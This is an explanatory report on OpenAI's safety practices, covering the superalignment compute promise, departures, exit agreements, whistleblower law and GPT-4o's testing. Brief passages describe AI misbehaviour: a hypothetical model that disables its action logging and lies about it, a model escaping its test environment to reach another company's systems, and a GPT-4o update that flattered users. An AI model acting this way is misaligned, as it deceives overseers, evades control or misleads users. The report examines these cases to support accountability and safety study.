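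It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. The team existed for about ten months of the promised four years. If OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power each year, it was far behind. If it promised 20% in total, spread evenly over the four years, it could have delivered the 5% due each year while the team remained far below 20%. Kahn's sources gave no figure for what the team received, so nobody outside the company can tell which case applies. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the computing power in the last year, it has until July 2027.

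Saving most of the compute for the end could make sense, since the plan was to build an automated researcher first and run it at scale afterwards. But if OpenAI had such a schedule, it could easily have told the team, and apparently it didn't. The refused requests matter whatever the schedule was, because they kept researchers from running experiments they wanted to run.

### OpenAI's later account of the promise

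On 22 July 2024 five U.S. senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to devote 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was devoting. They left out the qualification that the 20% applied to computing resources "secured to date".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company was upholding the commitment. He kept the original limit of 20% of the resources that OpenAI "had secured", to be used over several years. He added that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not to one team. Altman wrote much the same on 1 August, in a post that NDTV reproduced, but he described the promise of the previous July as "at least 20% of the computing resources", without limiting it to what OpenAI had already secured.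 Taken literally, that is a far bigger promise than the original, though it was probably just loose wording.

Kwon was partly right. In the 2023 announcement OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it had not reserved every chip for Sutskever and Leike. But it had reserved the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI that is much smarter than people to do what people intend. The announcement described work on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of ChatGPT as existing efforts that the new team would add to. Chips that OpenAI uses to stop ChatGPT from giving abusive answers therefore count towards the 20% under Kwon's version of the promise, but not under the original. OpenAI could meet the 2024 version without giving superintelligence research any more computing power.

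### Leike's resignation

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI, or human-level AI, that was "both safe and beneficial". According to Kahn, Sutskever had not helped direct the superalignment team since November 2023, so his statement is poor evidence of how OpenAI treated the team after that.

Leike, who was still running the team, was much harsher. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his posts of 17 May the same day. In them, he complained that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had been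 "sailing against the wind" in recent months, had sometimes struggled for compute, and was finding it harder and harder to do its research.

Leike's complaints were about priorities and resources. He was very well placed to describe his own team's computing power. His criticism of the whole company's safety culture was an informed opinion, and he offered no example that an outsider could check. He did not accuse OpenAI of skipping a test on any particular model, releasing a model it knew to be dangerous or hiding a result. He also did not write that OpenAI had broken the 20% promise, although he had co-written the announcement. He ended by telling OpenAI's staff that he was counting on them to change the culture, so he presumably thought change was still possible.

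Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. That gives him an interest in OpenAI's reputation, but the accounts Kahn gathered match his account of the chip shortage.

Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work as the stakes rose. They wrote that they weren't sure when their next models would reach the company's safety bar and that it was fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In the reply, as Kahn and Axios report it, they did not dispute that the team had lacked resources. They argued for a different approach, with tight feedback and rigorous testing of the models OpenAI was building. Kahn read this as a shift away from theoretical work on controlling more powerful future models.

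In July 2023 OpenAI argued that existing methods would fail on much smarter systems and that the field needed breakthroughs. Someone who disagrees, and thinks researchers learn most from current models, could in good faith move chips from superalignment to testing. But Altman and Brockman did not explain what had changed since July 2023.

### Two teams dissolved

OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team right after Leike left. It told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was reassigning them within the company, and said publicly that their work would continue in other groups.

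Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, partly defended the reorganisation but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough weight. Safety researchers who work beside the people training the models can influence those models directly, which an isolated team may struggle to do. But a team with its own leader and budget can complain when the budget doesn't arrive. Once its members are scattered, it is much harder to tell how much computing power superintelligence research is getting.

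OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team next. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving. His economic researchers moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the others went to various teams. Some projects passed to a new group called Mission Alignment. Rosie Campbell, who left soon afterwards, later testified that OpenAI's mission would be difficult to achieve without the kind of work the AGI Readiness team did, The Mendocino Voice reported.

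### Counting the departures

The best-known figure for the loss of staff comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Fortune interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). He said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, by which he meant the long-term problem of keeping very capable AI under control, and that about 16 remained in August 2024. That is a loss of nearly half (47%).

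This headcount came from Kokotajlo, who had quit in April but still had friends at the company, and not from company records. The article names eight people who had left, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Adding Sutskever and Leike makes ten, so most of the 14 are easy to account for. The starting figure of 30 is less certain. By Kahn's count, the superalignment team alone still had about 25 members after its leaders resigned, which would leave very few long-term safety researchers elsewhere in the company. Either Kokotajlo was using a narrow definition or one of the two numbers is wrong. Because the group is so small, counting five more people who stayed would lower the loss to 40%.

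By October, Meyer (2024) was writing in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left, a broader claim than Kokotajlo had made. According to Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, many dozens of employees were still working on AI safety in May 2024, and most of them fell outside Kokotajlo's count because they worked on current models or on policy.

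Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he admitted he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate, and did not contest the numbers.

In the same interview, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. This allegation comes closer to suppression, but he did not describe a blocked paper that reported dangerous behaviour by a model, which would be a suppressed finding. Research on AGI risk also includes forecasts, policy proposals and arguments about systems that nobody has built, and a company can withhold any of those without hiding a test result.

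### Brundage's case that nobody was ready

Brundage's statement is milder than Leike's and broader in scope. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he argued that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier developer, nor the rest of the world was ready for AGI. By "ready" he meant able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and for general benefit. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He distinguished being ready from being on track to be ready in time, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be.

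He gave two reasons why AI companies cut corners. First, a company's interests differ from society's, because a company that releases a risky model collects the revenue while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Second, companies can't verify one another's promises. Two developers might each prefer to spend six months on safety work if the other does too. But each suspects that its rival will skip the work, or will promise to do it and later change its mind, and neither can check what the other is doing. A developer that waits while its rival doesn't will lose customers, so both rush.

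Brundage accepted that commercial incentives sometimes favour safety. A company whose chatbot insults users, for example, will lose them. But he thought those incentives were weakest for risks that are new, hard to define, or unlikely but enormous. The risks Superalignment was meant to address fit that description well. The benefits of its work were years away, and since OpenAI planned to share the results widely, rivals would have gained from them without committing their own chips. The 20% promise also illustrates his point about verification. It was public and numerical, yet a year later neither senators nor journalists could establish whether OpenAI was keeping it.

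In these remarks Brundage did not accuse OpenAI of a particular failure, and he wrote that the one about companies neglecting safety was "not a comment specifically about OpenAI". He had reasons to be tactful. He was still an employee when he published, Altman had commented on a draft, and he had not yet decided whether to accept OpenAI's offer to fund his next project. He also praised the company in places, calling recent additions to its board a step in the right direction. But tact would have led him to understate OpenAI's problems, so his verdict that it wasn't ready carries some weight. He left mainly because he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to put some limits on what its researchers publish, and had helped to write OpenAI's, but for him the limits had "become too much".

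### Experiments that nobody ran

Nearly all of these complaints describe a weak process. Leike and Saunders, like Kahn's sources, said that OpenAI underfunded safety research. Kokotajlo said it was losing its safety researchers, and Brundage said the whole industry was unprepared. OpenAI may also have misreported how it carried out its 20% promise. Kwon told senators that the company was upholding the commitment, but his answer was misleading if it was doing so only by counting work that the original promise left out. Showing that would require OpenAI's internal computing budgets, which it has not published.

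Underfunding also affects how much anyone can conclude from the lack of suppressed findings. The superalignment team planned to automate searches for bad behaviour in models, and to train models to be misaligned on purpose to check whether its methods would catch the worst cases. If such a check showed that the methods missed a deceptive model, OpenAI would have an alarming result and would have to decide whom to tell. But if management refused the team the GPUs to run the check, there would be no result, and a whistleblower who later searched the company's files would find only the declined request.

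OpenAI's managers had an ordinary reason to refuse the requests, because chips were scarce and paying customers wanted them. None of Kahn's sources alleged anything more sinister, and the refusals don't show that managers were trying to avoid bad news. Much of the lost work would have produced methods for controlling future systems, and little or no evidence against the models OpenAI was selling in 2024. But some of it could have turned up dangerous behaviour, so the fact that nobody from the team has reported a buried result is only weak evidence that there was nothing to find.

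## The "Right to Warn" letter and OpenAI's exit agreements

Some former OpenAI employees may have kept quiet because they had signed contracts that forbade them to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, which barred departing employees from criticising the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares that could be worth millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements also barred former staff from revealing internal information. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind protested against such contracts in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

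### What the signatories claimed

The signatories mainly complained that AI companies keep what they know about risk to themselves and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. They didn't believe that custom-made corporate structures (OpenAI's nonprofit board is one example) were enough to change this. That left employees among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

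This claim is about access and incentives, and it could be true even if no company had ever hidden a test result. Any carmaker has "substantial non-public information" about its brakes, and a driver can reasonably want a law that makes carmakers publish crash data without having evidence that a particular car's brakes fail. The signatories' doubt that all the companies would share such information voluntarily is a prediction. They did not name a hidden test result, a model that behaved dangerously or an executive who knew about it.

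TIME's headline, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public*, turns a general complaint about secrecy into an accusation of concealing known dangers. Google DeepMind did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Eleven of the 13 signatories came from OpenAI. Five had left the company and signed by name: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked there. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Three prominent AI scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter's demands but did not vouch for any claims about what had happened inside OpenAI.

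The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with equity that someone has already earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees take their concerns to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
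4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

These demands are fairly moderate, since the signatories accepted that employees should try a proper anonymous channel before going public, once one existed. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's anonymous "integrity hotline", but a company hotline doesn't meet the second principle, which called for a channel that also reached regulators and an outside body. Someone who wanted to publish a hidden test result would have needed the fourth principle, because the third still protects trade secrets.

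### Did contracts explain the lack of detail?

Casey Newton, the journalist behind Platformer, sympathised with the signatories but thought their charges were thin. The only specific complaint he found in the accompanying New York Times story was Kokotajlo's, about Microsoft's test in India. He objected that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to their own companies' products and decisions. He also noted that, as the letter itself suggested, the signatories' contracts may have prevented them from saying more.

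That explanation only partly applies to Kokotajlo. He had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, so he was free to criticise OpenAI. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, but he disclosed quite a lot about the inside of the company in the Times story, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Besides describing the India test, he said he had told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but not much changed.

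If Kokotajlo was willing to reveal all this, he also had good reason to mention any hidden test result he knew of. But an unpublished test result is more clearly a trade secret than a conversation with his boss, so he may have thought it riskier to reveal. As a governance researcher, he may also never have seen one.

A confidentiality agreement explains why the signatories gave no details, but it explains less well why they didn't say they had any. They could have written that at least one company had concealed evidence of a dangerous model, without naming either. The letter had 13 signatories from two companies, six of them anonymous, so it would have been hard to work out who knew. Perhaps they thought that even that statement would breach their contracts, or perhaps they knew of no such evidence, which would also be consistent with the letter's wording.

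### How the exit agreements worked

OpenAI threatened to take away former employees' vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Claims Ignorance on Equity Clawbacks But Data Says Otherwise* describes several conditions in OpenAI's documents, including one under which former employees would lose this equity if they did not sign a "general release" within 60 days. Such a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue an employer over past disputes, but OpenAI's version also contained the ban on criticism.

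The ban lasted for life, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, according to a passage by the Vox reporter Kelsey Piper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize OpenAI approved of the company or had signed away the right to complain.

Even after a former employee signed the release, OpenAI could reduce their vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could also decide who took part in tender offers, the organised sales in which employees could turn their equity into cash. A former employee who annoyed the company might therefore keep valuable equity but have no way to sell it.

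*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post written to identify which former employees were still under the ban, quotes one such clause. The employee promises not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Defamation generally means a false statement, so by listing "disparaging" separately the clause appears to cover true criticism as well. It also applies to statements to "any third party", which on a plain reading includes a government regulator.

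Kokotajlo said his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. Companies often pay departing staff extra in return for such a promise. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. A California employment lawyer called this "egregious and unusual" in a comment to Vox that Business Insider repeated.

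OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The threat could still keep former employees silent, because few people would risk most of their savings on a guess that the company wouldn't carry it out.

### The reversal and what Altman knew

Within days of Vox's first report on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from theirs. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. In a tweet quoted by Gizmodo, he said he "should have" known.

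Vox then published leaked company documents that made this hard to believe. Altman's signature was on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 that gave the company its power over vested equity.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019. He said his team had noticed it about a month earlier and that he was to blame for the delay. But Vox reported, in a passage that the blogger Hasnain reproduces, that Kwon had signed a separation letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units".

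The signatures date from the time, so they are good evidence that both men approved the terms, but weaker evidence of what either man remembered or understood. Chief executives sign long legal documents they haven't read closely, and Altman's "this" could have meant the pressure on departing staff rather than the clause itself. Kwon's position is more awkward because his letter stated the condition plainly.

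Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a three-page declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements and his involvement in them. Goldman (2025) reported in April, in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that the declaration was attached to a brief that 12 former employees tried to file in the case. According to Futurism, Altman had told an all-staff meeting that he had not known about the clause, shortly before Vox published the documents with his signature.

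Markov usefully describes a denial to employees as well as to the public, but his case that it was a lie seems to depend on the same public documents. He then inferred that Altman was probably lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, in which the company promised to put safety research first and avoid a dangerous race. He called the charter a "smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. Markov based this judgement of Altman's character on an episode about contracts, not on evidence about a model.

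By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. OpenAI did not directly answer his allegations about Altman and said its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She did not rule on whether Markov was right.

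Altman's alleged lie about the exit agreements matters here because the agreements discouraged other people from reporting dangerous results or skipped safety reviews. Even if he lied, he wasn't hiding such a result or review himself.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

A few weeks after the open letter, whistleblowers from OpenAI raised the agreements with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. SEC rules prohibit contracts that discourage employees or investors from reporting concerns to regulators. A seven-page letter to the agency, dated 1 July 2024, referred to a formal complaint the whistleblowers had already filed. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that the letter's senders represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers.

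The Washington Post (2024), which broke the story, reported that whistleblowers alleged workers could have faced penalties for raising concerns about OpenAI with federal regulators. According to Whistleblower Network News, the central defect was that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reported that the whistleblowers wanted the agency to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review the company's efforts to fix them.

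The complaint had a stronger legal basis than the open letter. The letter's signatories admitted that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal, so ordinary whistleblower law did not cover warnings about them. The SEC complainants alleged that the agreements themselves broke the law, which regulators could check by reading them. The complaint was still only an accusation, however, and as reported in the press, it described restrictions on what OpenAI's staff could say but no particular danger that OpenAI had hidden.

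Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, obtained a copy of the July letter. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for OpenAI's revised agreements and for details of any SEC investigations since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Any such requests would mean that staff believed they needed permission.

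### What people said after their release

OpenAI created a rough natural experiment when it lifted its ban on criticism, because former employees could now speak against the company but were still bound by their confidentiality agreements.

| What a former employee might want to say | Under the exit agreement | After release from it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders neglect safety | Forbidden | Allowed |
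| A test that OpenAI has published was badly designed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An unpublished test found that a model was dangerous | Forbidden | Still forbidden by the confidentiality agreement |

Hilton, who had been under one of the exit agreements until shortly before, signed the open letter. Saunders told senators that OpenAI had put deployment ahead of rigour. In April 2025, 12 former employees tried to join Musk's case, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. They included Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Wainwright and Rosie Campbell, and most of the group had worked on AI safety or policy. None of these people publicly said that OpenAI had hidden a dangerous result. Their complaints were about governance, priorities and candour, and resembled what Kokotajlo, who was never under the ban, was already saying.

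So if there was a hidden result, both the ban on criticism and the confidentiality agreements helped keep it secret. The experiment can't show whether there was one, because the release changed nothing for unpublished results (the bottom row of the table). Former employees may have known of no such result, or they may have known of one and kept to their confidentiality agreements.

The release was also less clear-cut than the table suggests. Some people hesitated to say that OpenAI had released them, because they had promised never to mention the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted only seven people who had said publicly that the terms did not apply to them. They included Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, and three others who had either not signed or never received the agreement. OpenAI had probably released many more who had not said so publicly.

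Former employees who still hold OpenAI equity lose money if a scandal reduces its value, which can discourage them from speaking even after the company withdraws its threats. Markov spoke despite this, but others may have chosen to stay quiet.

### What US law now protects

California has since given some AI employees a legal right to report dangers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025, and its whistleblower rules took effect in January 2026. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against one who does. The employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate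 or fix the problem.

The definitions narrow this a good deal. As FindLaw sets out, a covered employee is one whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
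- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Older California law gives all employees, including those outside the safety team, a broader right to report legal violations to the government. SB 53 made that right more useful by creating new violations. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a large developer now breaks the law if it makes materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or fails to follow its own published safety framework.

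Suppose that Tarn, the invented company whose model switched off the program that recorded its actions and lied about it, is a large developer under the Act. A member of its safety team could report the 14 bad runs to the attorney general if she had reasonable cause to believe that they revealed a catastrophic danger. If Tarn publicly denied that danger, any of its employees could report the false statement. In the version where Tarn cut its testing from three weeks to four days, they could also report the cut if Tarn had promised the longer test in its published framework. SB 53 would not clearly protect an employee who went to a newspaper in any of these cases.

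LawAI lists that as one of several gaps. SB 53 does not cover contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A wronged employee can also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press criticised the definition of a covered employee as too narrow. The new provisions also don't mention former employees, who made up eight of the open letter's 13 signatories.

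Which companies the law covers is uncertain. A frontier developer is a company that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and some of the duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, so Google DeepMind's staff could not be sure that the law helped them.

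SB 53 comes closest to meeting the second of the open letter's four principles. A large developer must let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, update them every month on its response, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. But it does not stop companies from banning public criticism, and it does not adopt the fourth principle, which would protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

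Retaliation is also hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal.

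SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee even without the report. But worries about child safety would not usually fall under the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, so an employee in her position might not benefit.

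There is no equivalent federal law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing, which rarely include the dangers of an AI model. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the danger in advance and warned the government.

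The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties, would fill much of this gap. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and the danger falls short of California's threshold. Grassley's office said that 22 groups had written to the responsible committee in support. But the committee had not acted on the bill by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

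That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. The amendment offered nearly identical protections and extended them to contractors. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. All of these were still proposals in August 2026.

In October, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers among current and former workers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office. The bill is not specific to AI, but unlike SB 53, it explicitly mentions former workers.

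## The one-week safety test of GPT-4o and the model's later flattery

About five weeks after the open letter, three people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing gave the Washington Post details that the letter had lacked. Speaking anonymously because they feared retaliation, they said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests for catastrophic risks on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024 and used to power ChatGPT. A year later, OpenAI released an update to the same model, then withdrew the update within days because it made the model too flattering.

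### A week of tests and a party

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, according to the Post's report, which the Sun Journal reprinted. OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. Before testing began, the company had invited staff to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices. One of the three people complained that OpenAI had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and said that "we basically failed at the process."

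Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokeswoman, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said that OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests and had at first held back some multimedia features to keep working on their safety. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, confirmed to the Post that the tests had taken one week and said this was enough time to complete them. But he called the timing "squeezed" and the approach "just not the best way to do it", and said the team had resolved not to do it again.

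Both sides agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. The preparedness team member had an obvious interest in defending his work, but he described preparations that the critics had left out. In April he had warned executives, including Mira Murati, that time would be tight, and they had agreed that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team then did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

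The fallback plan makes the party look less reckless. If OpenAI was going to launch one version or the other in May, it could sensibly send invitations before it knew which. But the plan depended on somebody recognising an alarming result in time, and the preparedness team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have only a limited time to analyse the results. Somebody would probably have noticed a clear failure anyway, but an ambiguous result that might have needed another week of experiments was more likely to be missed.

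The Post's sources described a weak safety process. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass the tests, but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. OpenAI's own tester conceded much of this. None of the sources said that the tests had found something dangerous that OpenAI then hid.

If they were right, a leaked test report would show only passes. To judge how reliable those passes were, an outsider would also need to know how long and how hard the testers had tried to make the model behave dangerously.

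### What OpenAI published in August

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch and less than a month after the Post's report. It had released GPT-4 and its card in the same month. The delay was partly excusable because the GPT-4o card dealt mainly with voice features, which were still in a limited trial. But people had been using the text version since May without an official report on its risks.

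The testers covered four areas of catastrophic risk.

| Area | Test | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking contests, with ten attempts at each | The model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from a special version that never refused | GPT-4o did not help enough to reach the medium threshold | Low |
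| Persuasion | The model's articles and chats competed with professionals' articles to change political opinions | The model was no more persuasive overall, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons | Borderline medium |
| Autonomy | 100 trials of tasks such as setting up another AI model on a rented server | The model completed some steps but no whole task | Low |

OpenAI gave each model an overall rating equal to its highest rating in any area, so GPT-4o was rated medium. OpenAI's rules allowed the release of models at that level. The company also published the one result that had crossed a threshold, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to make the model look as harmless as possible.

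OpenAI did not mention the rushed week in its account of these tests. It wrote that it had run them throughout training and development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The week in May may have been that final sweep. That would fit the fallback plan, which relied on an earlier, already tested version, and would mean GPT-4o was tested for more than a week in total. But the public got the final version, and further training can change what a model can do.

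The company did not date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results its advisers had when they approved the launch. At least one study cannot have fitted into the week, because researchers measuring how persuasive the model's voice was surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later.

Other checks came after the launch. Outside red teamers worked from early March to late June, though by the end they were testing the unreleased voice features. METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version. METR tested it on 86 tasks and found no significant increase over GPT-4 in its ability to act on its own. Apollo thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could do catastrophic harm by outwitting its overseers. These findings suggest that the employees who expected GPT-4o to pass were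 right about the model. But if either group had found something alarming, millions of people would already have been using it.

In August 2024, OpenAI also disclosed a risk outside the four areas: users might come to rely on GPT-4o emotionally. During early testing, some people had talked to the model as if they were forming a bond with it, in one case telling it "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases seemed harmless but that it would study emotional reliance further. It did not rate the risk, so under the framework emotional reliance could not have delayed a release, however severe it was.

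### How an update made the model flatter people

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after the launch, and an update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model much more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that when someone mockingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

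The flattery came from the last stage of training. In that stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on several "reward signals", such as whether they are correct and safe, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

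For example, suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. With invented numbers, a candid answer might score 8 on the main signal and 3 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.5 to 5.4. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 5.5, so the training favours flattery even though nobody decided to reward it.

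OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before releasing it:

- Automated tests of skills such as maths and coding, and of the model's chat performance and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety tests looked mostly for help that the model might give to malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the versions with the best scores for intelligence and safety went on to a trial with users.
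- In that trial, a small share of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that these users were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of these checks measured sycophancy itself. That is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's own guidelines for its models discouraged it, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

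OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had subjective doubts. It released the update because users in the trial had liked the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The users' approval was poor evidence in this case. OpenAI had trained the model partly to win people's approval, so its flattery was likely to improve its results in a trial that measured approval. Still, the decision wasn't absurd, since testers' hunches are often wrong and a company should care what its users prefer.

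Complaints began at once. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that "We fell short", but the post was brief, and Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the post-mortem that OpenAI published on 2 May, a week after the release.

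### Was the testers' warning overruled or concealed?

OpenAI's post-mortem describes managers overruling a warning rather than concealing it. The testers' doubts were part of the discussion about whether to launch, and the managers went ahead anyway. Concealment would have meant keeping those doubts from the people making the decision or from others who ought to have known.

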